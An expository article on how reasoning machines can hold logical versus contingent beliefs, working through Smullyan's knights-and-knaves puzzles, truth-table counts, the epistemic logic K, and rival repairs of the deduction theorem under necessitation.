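# Logical and contingent beliefs in reasoning machines

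## Logical truths, contingent statements and what deduction can add

A reasoning machine is a device or program that holds certain sentences as true and derives further sentences from them by rules. Examples include theorem provers, databases that answer queries, and the idealised reasoners that logicians invent for their puzzles. Some of the sentences a machine holds may be truths of logic, such as "either it is raining or it is not raining". Others, such as "it is raining", depend on how the world happens to be. A program that applies nothing but rules of logic can believe that it is raining only if it starts from, or later receives, some premise that bears on the weather, as a short proof shows.

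The logician Raymond Smullyan illustrates the contrast between logical truths and contingent statements in *Forever Undecided* (1987), a book of puzzles about belief and provability. One person says that it will rain tomorrow and another says that it won't. Logic can't settle which of them is right, so they have to wait and see. A third person says that either it will rain or it won't, and this is already certain to be true. But as Ludwig Wittgenstein had pointed out in his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), someone who knows only that it is either raining or not raining knows nothing about the weather.

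For now, "the machine believes p" means only that p is among the sentences the machine holds as true. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed criteria for deciding whether such a state should be called a belief.

### Three senses of "non-logical belief"

The phrase "non-logical belief" is ambiguous. It can mean a belief that is not a logical truth, or one that the machine did not infer from anything. People also use it to criticize a belief as irrational or as contradicting the believer's other beliefs.

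Whether a belief is a logical truth does not depend on whether the program inferred it. Suppose a program holds "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the pavement is wet", and derives "the pavement is wet". The conclusion is not a logical truth, but there is nothing irrational about inferring it. A programmer can also store "it is raining or it is not raining" as a starting sentence, which gives the program a logical truth it never inferred. A program that holds both "it is raining" and "it is not raining" is inconsistent wherever the two sentences came from. McCarthy accepted that we will sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines, as we do to people, though he thought it might be especially important to keep inconsistency out of a machine's "purely analytic beliefs".

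Whether a belief about rain is a logical truth depends on its content. A perfectly logical machine can have no irrational beliefs and still believe things that are not logical truths. Its beliefs about the weather can be consistent, well supported and free of reasoning errors even if logic does not guarantee most of them.

### Definitions

A logical truth is a sentence that is true under every interpretation of its non-logical words. Logical words include "if", "and", "not", "all" and "some"; the rest, such as "rain" and "Socrates", can take any meaning of the right grammatical type. Logicians usually make this precise with structures, each consisting of a domain of objects and an assignment that fixes what each non-logical word applies to in that domain. A sentence is valid if it is true in every structure. Propositional logic is simpler because it treats whole sentences as unanalysed units,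 called atoms, and studies only how "not", "and", "or" and "if" combine them. An interpretation is then a valuation, which assigns true or false to each atom, and a logical truth is a tautology, a sentence that is true on every line of its truth table.

A contingent sentence is true in some possible situations and false in others. Some sentences are neither contingent nor logical truths. Contradictions are one example. Another, on most views, is "if a widow runs, then a female runs", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Truth* (2006) adapts from the medieval logician Albert of Saxony. No possible situation makes this sentence false, but "if a widow runs, then a log runs" has the same logical form and is not true. A machine equipped only with logic would therefore miss all the contingent truths and also some necessary ones, such as the sentence about widows, which depends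 on what "widow" means.

An empirical belief is a contingent belief that rests on observation, testimony or data. Not every contingent belief is empirical, since a program could add "it is raining" to its list of beliefs because a random number came up even. Philosophers disagree about whether logical truths are independent of experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine held that people could in principle reject any accepted sentence, including a logical truth, if doing so helped make sense of the empirical world. That dispute is about the grounds for accepting the laws of logic, and it doesn't affect which sentences are tautologies under the ordinary truth tables.

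A premise is a sentence from which a derivation starts. A premise that is built into a theory and is not a logical truth is a non-logical axiom of that theory. A theorem of a system is a sentence that can be derived from the system's axioms in a finite number of applications of its rules. Omitting the system causes confusion, because a sentence can be a theorem of one system and not of another. For example, "Socrates is mortal" is a theorem of a theory whose non-logical axioms are "Socrates is a man" and "all men are mortal". It is not a theorem of logic, because it is false on an interpretation where "mortal" applies to nothing. Logic alone yields the conditional "if Socrates is a man and all men are mortal, then Socrates is mortal", which would be true even if Socrates had not been a man. So if a report states only that a program proved that Socrates is mortal, readers can't tell whether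 the program found something out or only derived a consequence of what its authors had put in.

Finally, a set of sentences has logical closure if it contains every logical consequence of its members. Smullyan reaches this property by way of an imaginary computer that prints whatever it proves. He calls the computer logically qualified if it meets two conditions:

1. Sooner or later it proves every tautology.
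2. Whenever it has proved p and has proved "if p then q", it sooner or later proves q. (Logicians call this step modus ponens.)

Suppose the computer has proved "it is raining" and "it is cold". It also proves "if it is raining, then, if it is cold, it is raining and cold", because that sentence is a tautology. Applying modus ponens once gives "if it is cold, it is raining and cold", and applying it again gives "it is raining and cold". The two conditions therefore let the computer prove, by the same method, any consequence of any finite number of sentences it has proved. Real reasoners can't do this, a difficulty that epistemic logicians call the problem of logical omniscience.

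Neither condition forbids the computer to hold sentences that are not tautologies. The smallest closed set is the set of all tautologies. Adding "it is raining" and everything that follows from it gives another closed set. The largest closed set contains every sentence, and closure produces it from any sentence together with its negation. A machine that reaches this set has derived "it is raining" by valid steps, but it needed contradictory premises.

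### Two atoms and sixteen propositions

A small example makes it possible to count what logic delivers. Take two atoms, "it is raining" and "it is cold". There are four valuations: raining and cold, raining and not cold, cold and not raining, neither. Two sentences are equivalent if they are true at exactly the same valuations, and equivalent sentences can count as one proposition. Since a proposition is then nothing more than a yes or a no for each of the four valuations, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 of them. Wittgenstein wrote out the complete list in the *Tractatus*. Sorted by how much they leave open, they are:

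| Valuations at which it is true | Propositions | How many |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | the tautology | 1 |
| 3 | raining or cold; if raining then cold; if cold then raining; not both | 4 |
| 2 | raining; not raining; cold; not cold; raining if and only if cold; exactly one of the two | 6 |
| 1 | raining and cold; raining and not cold; cold and not raining; neither | 4 |
| 0 | the contradiction | 1 |

Fourteen of the sixteen are contingent. This count assumes that rain and cold are independent, so that each of the four valuations describes possible weather. If the atoms were "a widow runs" and "a female runs", the valuation that makes the first true and the second false would be impossible.

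The proportion of contingent propositions rises quickly with the number of atoms. For *n* atoms there are 2ⁿ valuations and 2 to the power 2ⁿ propositions, so three atoms give 256 propositions, of which 254 are contingent. Counted this way, there is always exactly one tautology. A logically qualified computer with no premises would print sentences for ever, such as "it is cold or it is not cold", "if it is raining then it is raining", and longer ones, all of which belong to the top row of the table.

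### Deduction from no premises

The computer stays in the top row because its rules are sound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic*, soundness means that no deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The rules of Smullyan's computer are sound in this sense, provided that it proves only what his two conditions and its premises require. At any valuation where its premises, if it has any, are true, every tautology is also true. If p and "if p then q" are both true at that valuation, so is q, because the conditional is false only when p is true and q is false. Each new line is therefore true at that valuation if the earlier lines were.

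Now suppose the computer starts with no premises and derives a sentence *s*. By soundness, *s* is true at every valuation where no premise is false. Since there are no premises, that covers every valuation, so *s* is a tautology. A contingent proposition in the table is false at one or more valuations, so the computer cannot derive a contingent sentence without premises. This rules out "it is raining", which is false at two of the four valuations.

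Adding rules would not remove this limit. Classical propositional logic is also complete, which means that every valid argument already has a derivation, so a better program could not validly derive anything more. If an engineer added a rule that produced "it is raining" from no premises, the program would produce the sentence in dry weather too. A richer language with "all" and "some" does not help either, because the same proof works with structures in place of valuations.

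The result generalises to machines that have premises. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on model-theoretic conceptions of logical consequence, a sentence is a logical consequence of a set of sentences if and only if every model of the set is a model of the sentence. In propositional logic, a model is a valuation at which the sentences are true. Let V(Γ) be the set of valuations at which every premise in a set Γ is true. If *s* follows from Γ, then *s* is true throughout V(Γ), so Γ already rules out every valuation that *s* rules out. A machine that derived every consequence of its premises would therefore exclude exactly the valuations that the premises already excluded.

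In the two-atom example one can watch this happen:

- With no premises, all four valuations remain open, and one proposition out of sixteen follows, the tautology.
- From "it is raining", which leaves two valuations open, four propositions follow: the premise itself, "raining or cold", "if cold then raining" and the tautology.
- From "it is raining or cold" together with "it is not raining", only one valuation survives, and eight propositions follow, among them "it is cold".
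- From a contradiction all sixteen follow.

Many contingent conclusions follow from a contingent premise, and the more possibilities the premises rule out, the more such conclusions follow, but none of them rules out a possibility that the premises left open.

Deduction can still be useful. In the third case the machine may have held "it is raining or cold" and "it is not raining" for some time without holding "it is cold", and after the derivation it can answer a question that it could not answer before. This is a real gain for large problems, since a truth table for twenty atoms has over a million lines and nobody sees at a glance what follows from a few hundred premises about them. Wittgenstein wrote that all propositions of logic say the same thing, "That is, nothing", because he measured a proposition by the possibilities it excludes. A long and difficult tautology excludes none, just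 like "it is raining or it is not". This measure is right for judging whether a machine has learned anything about the weather, but poor for judging how much work the machine has saved its user.

### Fixed rules and logical truths

Even if computers do nothing except follow formal rules, it doesn't follow that they can believe only truths of logic, because formal rules can produce other statements too. The rules of logic guarantee logical truths only when they start from no premises, and they are a small part of what a program can follow. A program could also have a rule to add "it is raining" to a list whenever the line from the moisture sensor carries a signal. A machine can obey this rule as rigidly as it obeys modus ponens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar rule that licenses speakers to say "It rains" when it rains, and observes that it is not "purely inferential".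 Purely inferential rules lead from sentences to sentences, whereas this one starts from the weather.

Engineers build computers out of elements that compute "and", "or" and "not", but a computer built this way can represent contingent propositions as well as logical truths. The word "logic" in descriptions of hardware adds to the confusion about this. An "and" element with two inputs computes the conjunction of whatever its inputs stand for. If they stand for "it is raining" and "it is cold", its output stands for the contingent proposition that it is raining and cold.

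Even full knowledge of a program is not enough to deduce every belief it will hold. McCarthy considers a program for which we have complete listings, so that we could determine its behaviour in any environment by simulation, without using the concept of belief. He argues that ascribing beliefs to it can still be useful, for instance when someone diagnoses a fault as a false belief before looking for the mechanism that caused it. The listing may let us deduce that *if* the sensor line carries a signal at noon, the program will hold "it is raining" a moment later, but it does not let us deduce that the line carries a signal at noon. The same program, with its rules unchanged, can hold "it is raining" on Monday and drop it on Tuesday because its input differs.

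### How new beliefs arrive

One of McCarthy's conditions for a satisfactory ascription of beliefs to a machine is that the set of beliefs should change in a reasonable way over time. He suggests that a new belief should either follow from earlier beliefs, logically or as a merely "plausible" consequence, or come from outside through the machine's input lines. Beliefs from outside may be communications in some language or observations, by which he means beliefs about the environment that rest on information from those lines.

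Logical consequences are the only new beliefs that can never rule out a possibility the old beliefs left open. A plausible consequence can rule one out. For example, inferring "it has rained" from "the pavement is wet" rules out a burst pipe, which the premise allowed, so the conclusion may be false even when the premise is true. This inference still needs an old belief about pavements to start from. A communication or an observation doesn't need an old belief, so either could give a first contingent belief to a machine that had held only tautologies.

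The list covers only new beliefs, not those a machine has when it is first switched on. McCarthy allows for these elsewhere in the paper, where he imagines robots that need theories about what other robots believe and want. He suggests that a designer might put the theories into the initial configuration or program a robot to acquire them by induction from its experience. A designer could also put "it is raining" into the initial configuration, which would give the machine a contingent belief before it received any input. Unless the designer had checked the weather, the belief would be true only by luck.

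## Smullyan's reasoner on the island of knights and knaves

In *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan replaces his logically qualified computer with a person. A reasoner of type 1 believes all tautologies and whatever follows by modus ponens from his beliefs. These are the computer's two conditions, with "believes" in place of "proves", so his beliefs are logically closed. A reasoner of type 1 could believe only tautologies, in which case he would have no opinion about the weather or about the honesty of anyone he met. Smullyan gives him opinions about people's honesty by sending him to the island of knights and knaves.

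Nobody could work through infinitely many tautologies in a finite life, so Smullyan concedes that his assumption implies "something like immortality". He asks us to imagine the reasoner as programmed to believe each tautology sooner or later. "He believes p" therefore means that he believes p at some time, perhaps a very late one. This simplifies the proofs, because Smullyan can usually ignore whether the reasoner has made a particular inference yet.

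### The rules of the island and what the natives say

The island has three rules:

1. Knights make only true statements.
2. Knaves make only false statements.
3. Every inhabitant is either a knight or a knave.

None of these rules is a tautology, so they are non-logical axioms for the reasoner. One could read the first two as definitions of "knight" and "knave", which would make them necessary but, like the sentence about widows, not logical truths. The third is contingent however one reads it, since most islands have inhabitants who sometimes tell the truth and sometimes lie.

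Smullyan distinguishes the assumption that the rules hold from the assumption that the reasoner believes they hold. The reasoner can use only what he believes, so it is not enough for Smullyan to tell his readers that the rules hold. The reasoner could land on an island of knights and knaves without knowing it, or believe the rules on an island where they are false. In one later problem in *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan calls it "immaterial" whether the rules really hold, since he is asking only what the reasoner will come to believe.

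The reasoner must also hear what the natives say to him. Let k be the proposition that a certain native is a knight, and suppose the native asserts some proposition q. If he is a knight, q is true. If q is true, he is a knight, because a knave would not have said it and every native is a knight or a knave. So where the rules hold, k is true if and only if q is true, and a reasoner who believes the rules and hears the native believes this biconditional. Smullyan adds that "the reasoner believes the rules and hears all statements" need mean only that whenever a native asserts q to the reasoner, the reasoner believes "k if and only if q".

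Put that way, belief in the rules resembles the program's rule about the moisture sensor, because an event outside the reasoner adds a sentence to his beliefs. The reasoner needs the rules to connect the native's words with the facts. He also needs the native's words, because from the rules alone he knows only that each inhabitant is a knight or a knave, and can't find out which.

If a native says "it is raining", the reasoner comes to believe that the native is a knight if and only if it is raining. This rules out two of the four combinations of native and weather, but leaves the weather open. If a native says "I am a knight", the reasoner comes to believe "k if and only if k", where k means "the native is a knight". This is a tautology that he would have believed anyway. Knights can say it truthfully and knaves can say it falsely, so hearing it doesn't help him. "I am a knave" becomes "k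 if and only if not k", a contradiction. Where the rules hold, no native can say this, since a knight would be lying and a knave would be telling the truth.

### A puzzle worked in full

In an early chapter of *Forever Undecided*, a census taker knocks on a door and asks the husband which of the couple are knights and which are knaves. "We are both knaves!" says the husband, and slams the door. Call the husband A and his wife B. There are four cases to check:

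| A | B | "B and I are both knaves" | Could A say it under the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | false | no, because a knight would be lying |
| knight | knave | false | no, because a knight would be lying |
| knave | knight | false | yes |
| knave | knave | true | no, because a knave would be telling the truth |

Only the third case survives, so A is a knave and B is a knight.

The reasoner can get there without drawing up a table. Write *a* for "A is a knight" and *b* for "B is a knight", so that "not *a*" means that A is a knave. His derivation has three lines:

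1. If (*a* if and only if (not *a* and not *b*)), then (not *a* and *b*).
2. *a* if and only if (not *a* and not *b*).
3. Not *a* and *b*.

Line 1 is a tautology. It is true whatever propositions *a* and *b* stand for, and the reasoner would eventually have believed it even if he had never visited the island. Line 2 translates what A said. It is contingent, since it is false in three of the four cases, and the reasoner believes it because he believes the rules and heard A speak. Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2 by modus ponens. It is also contingent, so logic alone does not prove it, but it is a theorem of a theory that has line 2 as a non-logical axiom.

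Smullyan adds that the converse of line 1 is also a tautology. Lines 2 and 3 are therefore equivalent, and line 3 rules out no case that line 2 left open. The deduction is still useful to a census taker, who must record whether the husband and the wife are each a knight or a knave and cannot read this directly from line 2.

The reasoner doesn't believe A's statement, which is false, but from the fact that A made it he learns A's type and that B is a knight, although she has not spoken. Most of this comes from the rules of the island. *What Is the Name of This Book?*, an earlier puzzle book by Smullyan, includes a third type of islander, the normals, who sometimes tell the truth and sometimes lie. If A were a normal, his statement would still be false, since he is not a knave, and his wife could be of any type. A reasoner who still believed the original rules would go through the same three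 steps and reach a false conclusion about A without making a logical error.

The rules can also lead the reasoner to believe things that aren't about knights and knaves. Suppose a native says "If I am a knight, then there is gold on the island." This translates to "k if and only if (if k then there is gold)", which is true only when the native is a knight and there is gold, so the reasoner believes there is gold. Smullyan points out that no inhabitant could say "If I am a knight, then Santa Claus exists" unless Santa Claus did exist. On an ordinary island anybody could say it, and a visitor who mistakenly believed the rules held there would conclude, by valid steps, that Santa Claus exists.

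### A statement that no native can make

Smullyan says that someone *correctly believes* a proposition if he believes it and it is true. In *Forever Undecided*, he proves that no native can say "You will never correctly believe that I am a knight" to a type 1 reasoner, provided that the rules hold and that the reasoner believes them and hears whatever the natives say to him.

To prove it, let k be "the native is a knight" and let r be "the reasoner will at some time believe k". Believing k correctly means that k and r are both true, so the native would be asserting "not (k and r)". Suppose he asserts it.

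1. Because the rules hold, "k if and only if not (k and r)" is true.
2. "If (k if and only if not (k and r)), then k" is a tautology. To check it, suppose k is false. Then "k and r" is false, "not (k and r)" is true, and the biconditional fails. So the biconditional can't be true unless k is.
3. By steps 1 and 2, k is true. The native is a knight.
4. The reasoner believes the rules and heard the statement, so he believes the biconditional in step 1. Being of type 1, he also believes the tautology in step 2. He therefore comes to believe k, which makes r true.
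5. Now k and r are both true, so "not (k and r)" is false. The native, a knight, has made a false statement, which contradicts step 1.

The native therefore cannot have made the statement.

The proof does not require the reasoner to know anything about his own beliefs. Smullyan first assumes that if the reasoner knows something, he knows that he knows it, but later drops this assumption. The reasoner also does not need to argue by supposition, as people do when they say "Suppose he is a knave". Anything provable this way also has a direct proof, though usually a longer one.

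The biconditional in step 1 is consistent, since it is true when the native is a knight and the reasoner never believes that he is. Smullyan's example is a native who points to a corpse and says "You will never know that I'm a knight." He is right, and he may well be a knight. He could also say it to a deaf visitor, or to one who replies "That's interesting", walks away and never thinks about it again. The impossibility arises only when the listener believes the rules and is certain to draw the consequences, because his own reasoning then rules out the one case the biconditional left open.

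The argument also works without the island. Smullyan tells of a student who asks his theology professor whether God exists. The professor replies that God exists if and only if the student doesn't correctly believe that He does. By the same proof, if the student is of type 1 and believes the professor, the reply cannot be true. The student accepts his biconditional on the professor's word, whereas the visitor to the island, who has no initial belief that the native is honest, gets his from the rules. Each ends up believing something of the form "p if and only if I do not correctly believe p". Smullyan's general theorem is that no type 1 reasoner can correctly believe any proposition of that form.

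### Grounds for doubting the rules

Smullyan first presents the problem as an apparent paradox, with "know" in place of "correctly believe". The visitor works out that the native must be a knight. He then notices that he now knows this, although the native said he never would, and concludes that the native must be a knave. Smullyan remarks that a visitor might reasonably believe the rules when he arrives, but would have rational grounds for doubting them after running into this contradiction. He imagines that he and his readers would doubt them too. He then assumes, "to make the problem really interesting", that the reasoner believes the rules and goes on believing them.

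The visitor's doubt would be justified. If a type 1 reasoner believes the rules and hears a native say "You will never correctly believe that I am a knight", the theorem implies that the rules do not hold. The reasoner will come to believe that the native is a knight. If he is right, a knight has said something false, which breaks the rule that knights always tell the truth. If he is wrong, the native is not a knight but has made a true statement, so he cannot be a knave either, which breaks the rule that every native is one or the other.

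However, being of type 1 does not enable the reasoner to act on the doubt. The two conditions determine which beliefs he must add, never which he should remove. If he reaches a contradiction and keeps all his beliefs, closure will make him believe every proposition, including both that the rules hold and that they do not. He also cannot tell by logic alone that the rules are at fault, since he might have misheard the native. Smullyan says that a visitor who hears the similar statement "You will never believe that I am a knight" would be wisest to refuse to believe the rules, but the visitor could not derive this advice from his tautologies. Designers of knowledge bases have had to write separate rules for giving up beliefs.

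### What Smullyan assumes about belief

Smullyan's proofs use very little of what people ordinarily mean by "believes". In an exercise he replaces belief with a "perfectly arbitrary operation" that turns each proposition into another one, and asks the reader to show that a contradiction still follows from the corresponding assumptions. Later in *Forever Undecided* he gives a single treatment of reasoners who believe propositions, computers that print sentences and mathematical systems that prove them. The theorem about correct belief therefore has a counterpart for a printer whose output is logically closed. Both versions hold even if printers have no beliefs, so the mathematics does not support the claim that such a machine believes anything.

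One could try to build the rules into the logic, so that the reasoner need not believe them as premises. *The Logic of Knights, Knaves, Normals and Mutes* (Aszalós, 2000) partly does this by adding an operator for "x can say A", which is true when A is true and x is able to say true things, or when A is false and x is able to say false things. Knights can say only true statements and knaves only false ones, normals can say both, and mutes can say nothing. In this system, "if x can say A, and x can say nothing false, then A" is true at every valuation, so a reasoner could believe it without any premises. It is a logical truth because Aszalós fixed the meaning of "can say" in advance, as logicians fix the meaning of "and".

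A reasoner with this logic would still need contingent premises. The system leaves open what anyone has said and, because it allows for normals and mutes, whether everyone on a particular island is a knight or a knave. In the sample puzzle, each of three islanders says that another cannot say that the third is a knight, and the task is to prove that at least one of them is not a knight. The formula to prove is a conditional with the three statements in its "if" part. A reasoner can prove this conditional by logic alone, but he must meet the islanders to know that they made those statements.

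Smullyan does not explain why the reasoner believes the rules. He mentions a visitor who may have only other people's word that he is on such an island. In another story, the reasoner sets out for the island believing that if he believes the mineral baths will cure his rheumatism, then they will. He believes this because his family doctor, whom he trusts implicitly, told him so. (Smullyan uses the story to introduce Löb's theorem, a result about provability.) In both cases the belief comes from testimony, but the two type 1 conditions do not determine whom the reasoner trusts or whether he should. The reasoner also never mishears a native, and he has no degrees of belief, so he can't consider the rules merely probable.

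These simplifications are reasonable in a book that is working towards Gödel's theorems. Smullyan says that the island supplies a proposition of the right form and that any other source would do. But the simplifications leave out most of what one would want to know about a visitor who believed the rules of a real island. He could not have deduced the rules from experience, because they cover every statement that every inhabitant will ever make. If he checked a hundred statements and found that each native had either always told the truth or always lied, one of them could still break the pattern the next day. Asking the natives wouldn't settle the matter either, since if the rules were false, anyone might say they were true.

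## An agent in epistemic logic that learns it is raining

The visitor to the island could reach his conclusions without having any beliefs about his own beliefs. Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies knowledge and belief, has a symbol for believing, so its agents can have such beliefs as well as beliefs about the weather. If p is a sentence, then so are Bp, "the agent believes p", and BBp, "the agent believes that it believes p". Logicians use the same framework for knowledge, but with different axioms. In the Amsterdam master's thesis *Explicit belief, Justification terms and Quasi-consistent evidence*, Galema (2025) notes that what an agent knows must be true, whereas the usual axiom for belief requires only that the agent does not believe a contradiction.

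### The system K and its worlds

The basic system has two kinds of axiom and two rules:

1. Every tautology is an axiom.
2. Every sentence of the form "if the agent believes p and believes 'if p then q', then the agent believes q" is an axiom. This is the distribution axiom.
3. From p and "if p then q", infer q (modus ponens).
4. If p is a theorem, then Bp is a theorem (necessitation).

Fitting (1989), in *Modal Logics*, credits necessitation to Kurt Gödel and calls the smallest system of this kind K. "Theorem" in rule 4 means a theorem of K, with no further premises. Much of the trouble with the rain example comes from applying the rule to "it is raining", which is not a theorem of K.

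A reasoner of type 1 meets weaker conditions. His beliefs are closed under modus ponens, but he may not know this. The sentence "if I believe p and I believe 'if p then q', then I believe q" is true of him. But it is not a tautology, because a truth table treats its three clauses about belief as unrelated atoms, so he need not believe it. An agent that obeys K must believe it, because the sentence is an axiom and necessitation applies to axioms. Necessitation also makes this agent believe that it believes that it is raining or not raining, while a type 1 reasoner need only believe that it is raining or not raining.

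Logicians use possible worlds to find out what K leaves undecided. A model consists of a set of worlds, an accessibility relation between them, and a valuation that makes each atom true or false at each world. For belief, the worlds accessible from a world w are those the agent at w thinks may be actual. Bp is true at w if and only if p is true at every world accessible from w. The theorems of K are exactly the sentences that are true at every world of every model.

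A sentence is not a theorem of K if it is false at even one world in one model. "The agent believes it is raining" is false at any world from which a dry world is accessible. "The agent does not believe it is raining" is false at any world where all the accessible worlds are rainy. So K proves neither sentence and leaves open whether the agent believes it is raining.

The logical truth "it is raining or it is not raining" holds at every world, so the agent believes it at every world of every model, whatever the accessibility relation. The agent believes that it is raining only at worlds from which no dry world is accessible, and which worlds those are depends on something other than logic.

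In *Epistemic Logic and its Applications*, the computer scientists Davis and Morgenstern (1983; the printed date must be a mistake, because the tutorial notes cite work from 1993) admit that the definition of knowledge can look circular, since they explain accessibility by what the agent knows and then define what the agent knows by accessibility. They answer that the definition provides a concrete model for reasoning with a theory of knowledge that someone has already chosen, and that nobody can use it to find out what an agent knows in an actual situation. A modeller can therefore represent an agent that believes it is raining without explaining how the agent came to believe it.

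### Four worlds and an announcement

Take the atoms "it is raining" and "it is cold" again, and let each of the four valuations be one world. At first the agent can rule nothing out, so every world is accessible from every world. Suppose that it is in fact raining and cold, and that a reliable speaker announces that it is raining. The announcement removes the two dry worlds. (A user who adds a sentence to a knowledge base with the operation TELL does much the same.) The agent's beliefs change as follows:

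| Sentence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining or it is not raining | believed | believed |
| It is raining | not believed | believed |
| If it is cold, it is raining | not believed | believed |
| It is cold | not believed | not believed |
| The agent believes it is raining | not believed | believed |
| The agent does not believe it is raining | believed | not believed |

The last row contains a belief that the agent loses. Before the announcement, it correctly believed that it did not believe it was raining. If the speaker had said "It is raining and you don't believe it", the announcement would have eliminated the same two worlds, because the second half of the sentence was true at all four worlds. The sentence would have become false as soon as the agent accepted it.

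Removing worlds works only when the announcement is true. If the weather is dry and cold, removing the dry worlds would remove the actual world. A model of belief can instead keep all four worlds and delete only the links that lead to dry ones. At the dry, cold world, the agent then falsely believes that it is raining.

If a second speaker says that it is not raining, and the agent accepts this too, no accessible worlds remain. Bp is then true for every p, because p is false at no accessible world. The agent therefore believes everything, as a type 1 reasoner does after a contradiction. The consistency axiom for belief rules out this state but doesn't determine which announcement to reject.

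### Rain as an added axiom

There seems to be a shorter way to give the agent its belief, which is to write "it is raining" into the axioms and apply the rules. Hakli and Negri (2010), in *Does the deduction theorem fail for modal logic?*, quote an example of this kind from a chapter that Fitting wrote in 2007. It relies on the deduction theorem, according to which, if q is derivable from some premises together with p, then "if p then q" is derivable from those premises without p. People use this principle whenever they suppose something, draw a conclusion and then state the result as a conditional. Fitting's example concerns necessity, but with belief in its place the derivation runs:

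1. It is raining. (Added axiom.)
2. The agent believes it is raining. (From 1, by necessitation.)
3. If it is raining, the agent believes it is raining. (From 1 and 2, by the deduction theorem.)

Line 3 no longer depends on the added axiom, so it would be a theorem of K. The same steps would prove "if it is not raining, the agent believes it is not raining", and a similar conditional for every other sentence. Even without looking outside, the agent would believe every truth, and if its beliefs were consistent it would believe nothing false. In Fitting's original, line 3 is "if it is raining, it is necessarily raining", and he objects that "nothing would ever be contingent" if this were a theorem.

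The four-world model shows that line 3 is not a theorem. Before the announcement, the agent does not believe that it is raining at the world where it is raining and cold.

The mistake is to combine two ideas of what follows from a premise. If it is raining at every world of a model, then every accessible world is rainy and the agent believes it is raining, so in that sense the step from line 1 to line 2 is safe. But if it is raining only at the world under discussion, other accessible worlds may be dry. Hakli and Negri call an inference that preserves truth at each world a truth inference, and one that preserves only truth throughout a model a validity inference. Necessitation is a validity inference, while the deduction theorem needs truth inferences. The distinction makes no difference when every premise is a theorem, because theorems are true at every world, but it matters once someone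 adds a contingent premise.

### Four ways to block the derivation

Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi keep the necessitation rule unchanged. In *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), as Hakli and Negri report, they count q as provable from p if there is a sequence of steps ending in q, each of which is an axiom, p itself, or the result of applying a rule to earlier steps. On this definition, "the agent knows it is raining" is provable from "it is raining". The conditional "if it is raining, the agent knows it is raining" is not provable, so they conclude that the deduction theorem fails. This is consistent, but one can no longer suppose that it is raining, reason freely, and conclude with a conditional.

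Alexander Chagrov and Michael Zakharyaschev (1997) also let necessitation apply to premises, but prove a weaker deduction theorem. Each use of necessitation on a line that depends on the premise adds a clause to the "if" part of the final conditional. The rain derivation uses necessitation once, so it yields the harmless tautology "if it is raining and the agent believes it is raining, then the agent believes it is raining".

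Fitting separates two kinds of premise. A global premise holds at every world of the model, and a local premise holds at the world under discussion. "It is raining" is local. In his 2007 version, a derivation starts with axioms and global premises, and necessitation is available there. Local premises come in afterwards, when necessitation is no longer allowed, so nobody can apply it to the rain. (His 1989 summary prints the order the other way round, with local premises allowed only before the first use of necessitation. This must be a mistake, since it would permit the step from line 1 to line 2.)

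The 1989 summary also has a deduction theorem for each kind of premise. For local premises it is the usual one. For a global premise p, Fitting shows that whatever follows from it also follows from the infinite list of local premises p, Bp, BBp and so on. Someone who adds "it is raining" as an axiom has therefore assumed that it is raining, that the agent believes it, that the agent believes that it believes it, and so on, so line 2 was already part of the assumption.

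Hakli and Negri restrict necessitation to sentences derived without assumptions. They compare this with a familiar restriction on the word "all". We may conclude that everything is mortal if we prove that x is mortal without assuming anything about x, but not if we assumed that x is mortal.

With this restriction, they prove the deduction theorem in its ordinary form. The difficult case is a derivation from p whose last line, Bq, comes from necessitation. The restriction requires q to be a theorem, so Bq is a theorem whether or not p is true, and "if p then Bq" follows by propositional logic. They also prove, using a sequent calculus, that Bp is not derivable from p when p is an atom such as "it is raining". In this type of proof system, one can check every rule that might have produced a given line. Only the modal rule could have produced a line that derives Bp from p, and that rule would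 require p to be a theorem.

| Repair | Can one derive "the agent believes it is raining" from "it is raining"? | Deduction theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Fagin and co-authors | yes | fails |
| Chagrov and Zakharyaschev | yes | holds with extra clauses |
| Fitting | only if the premise is global | one version for each kind of premise |
| Hakli and Negri | no | holds in its ordinary form |

The disagreement is about what "derivable from" should mean. With no premises, all four approaches yield the same theorems, and line 3 is not one of them.

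For a premise about the weather, Hakli and Negri's restriction seems best, because it is simple and preserves the way people ordinarily reason from suppositions. Fitting's distinction is useful when a premise ought to hold at every world. His example is the schema "if it is necessary that p, then p", which logicians add to K to get a stronger logic. Necessitation should apply to this schema. The rules of the island of knights and knaves could be another example. If they were global premises, they would be true, the reasoner would believe them, and he would believe that he believed them.

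None of the repairs gives the agent the belief that it is raining. To model an agent that has learned this, the modeller must either add "the agent believes it is raining" as a premise or remove the worlds where it is not raining.

### Logical omniscience

The agent gets no belief about the weather from K alone, but it gets many other beliefs. If q follows from p, then "if p then q" is a theorem. The agent believes this theorem by necessitation, so if it also believes p, it believes q by distribution. It also believes every other theorem, so it is logically omniscient, like Smullyan's computer. An agent that believes the axioms of arithmetic would believe everything that follows from them, including theorems that no mathematician has yet proved. If two sentences are logically equivalent, an agent that believes one also believes the other.

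Jaakko Hintikka introduced the possible-worlds interpretation of epistemic logic in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Galema quotes his warning that we cannot infer that someone knows q merely because they know p and q follows from p, since they may not see that it follows. *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* (Parikh, 2007) takes an example from Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. It follows that the ball costs five cents, but 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan gave the wrong answer. Parikh calls believers incomplete if they fail to endorse a consequence of sentences they endorse, and incoherent if they deny it. A student who accepts both facts about the prices but insists that the ball costs ten cents is incoherent.

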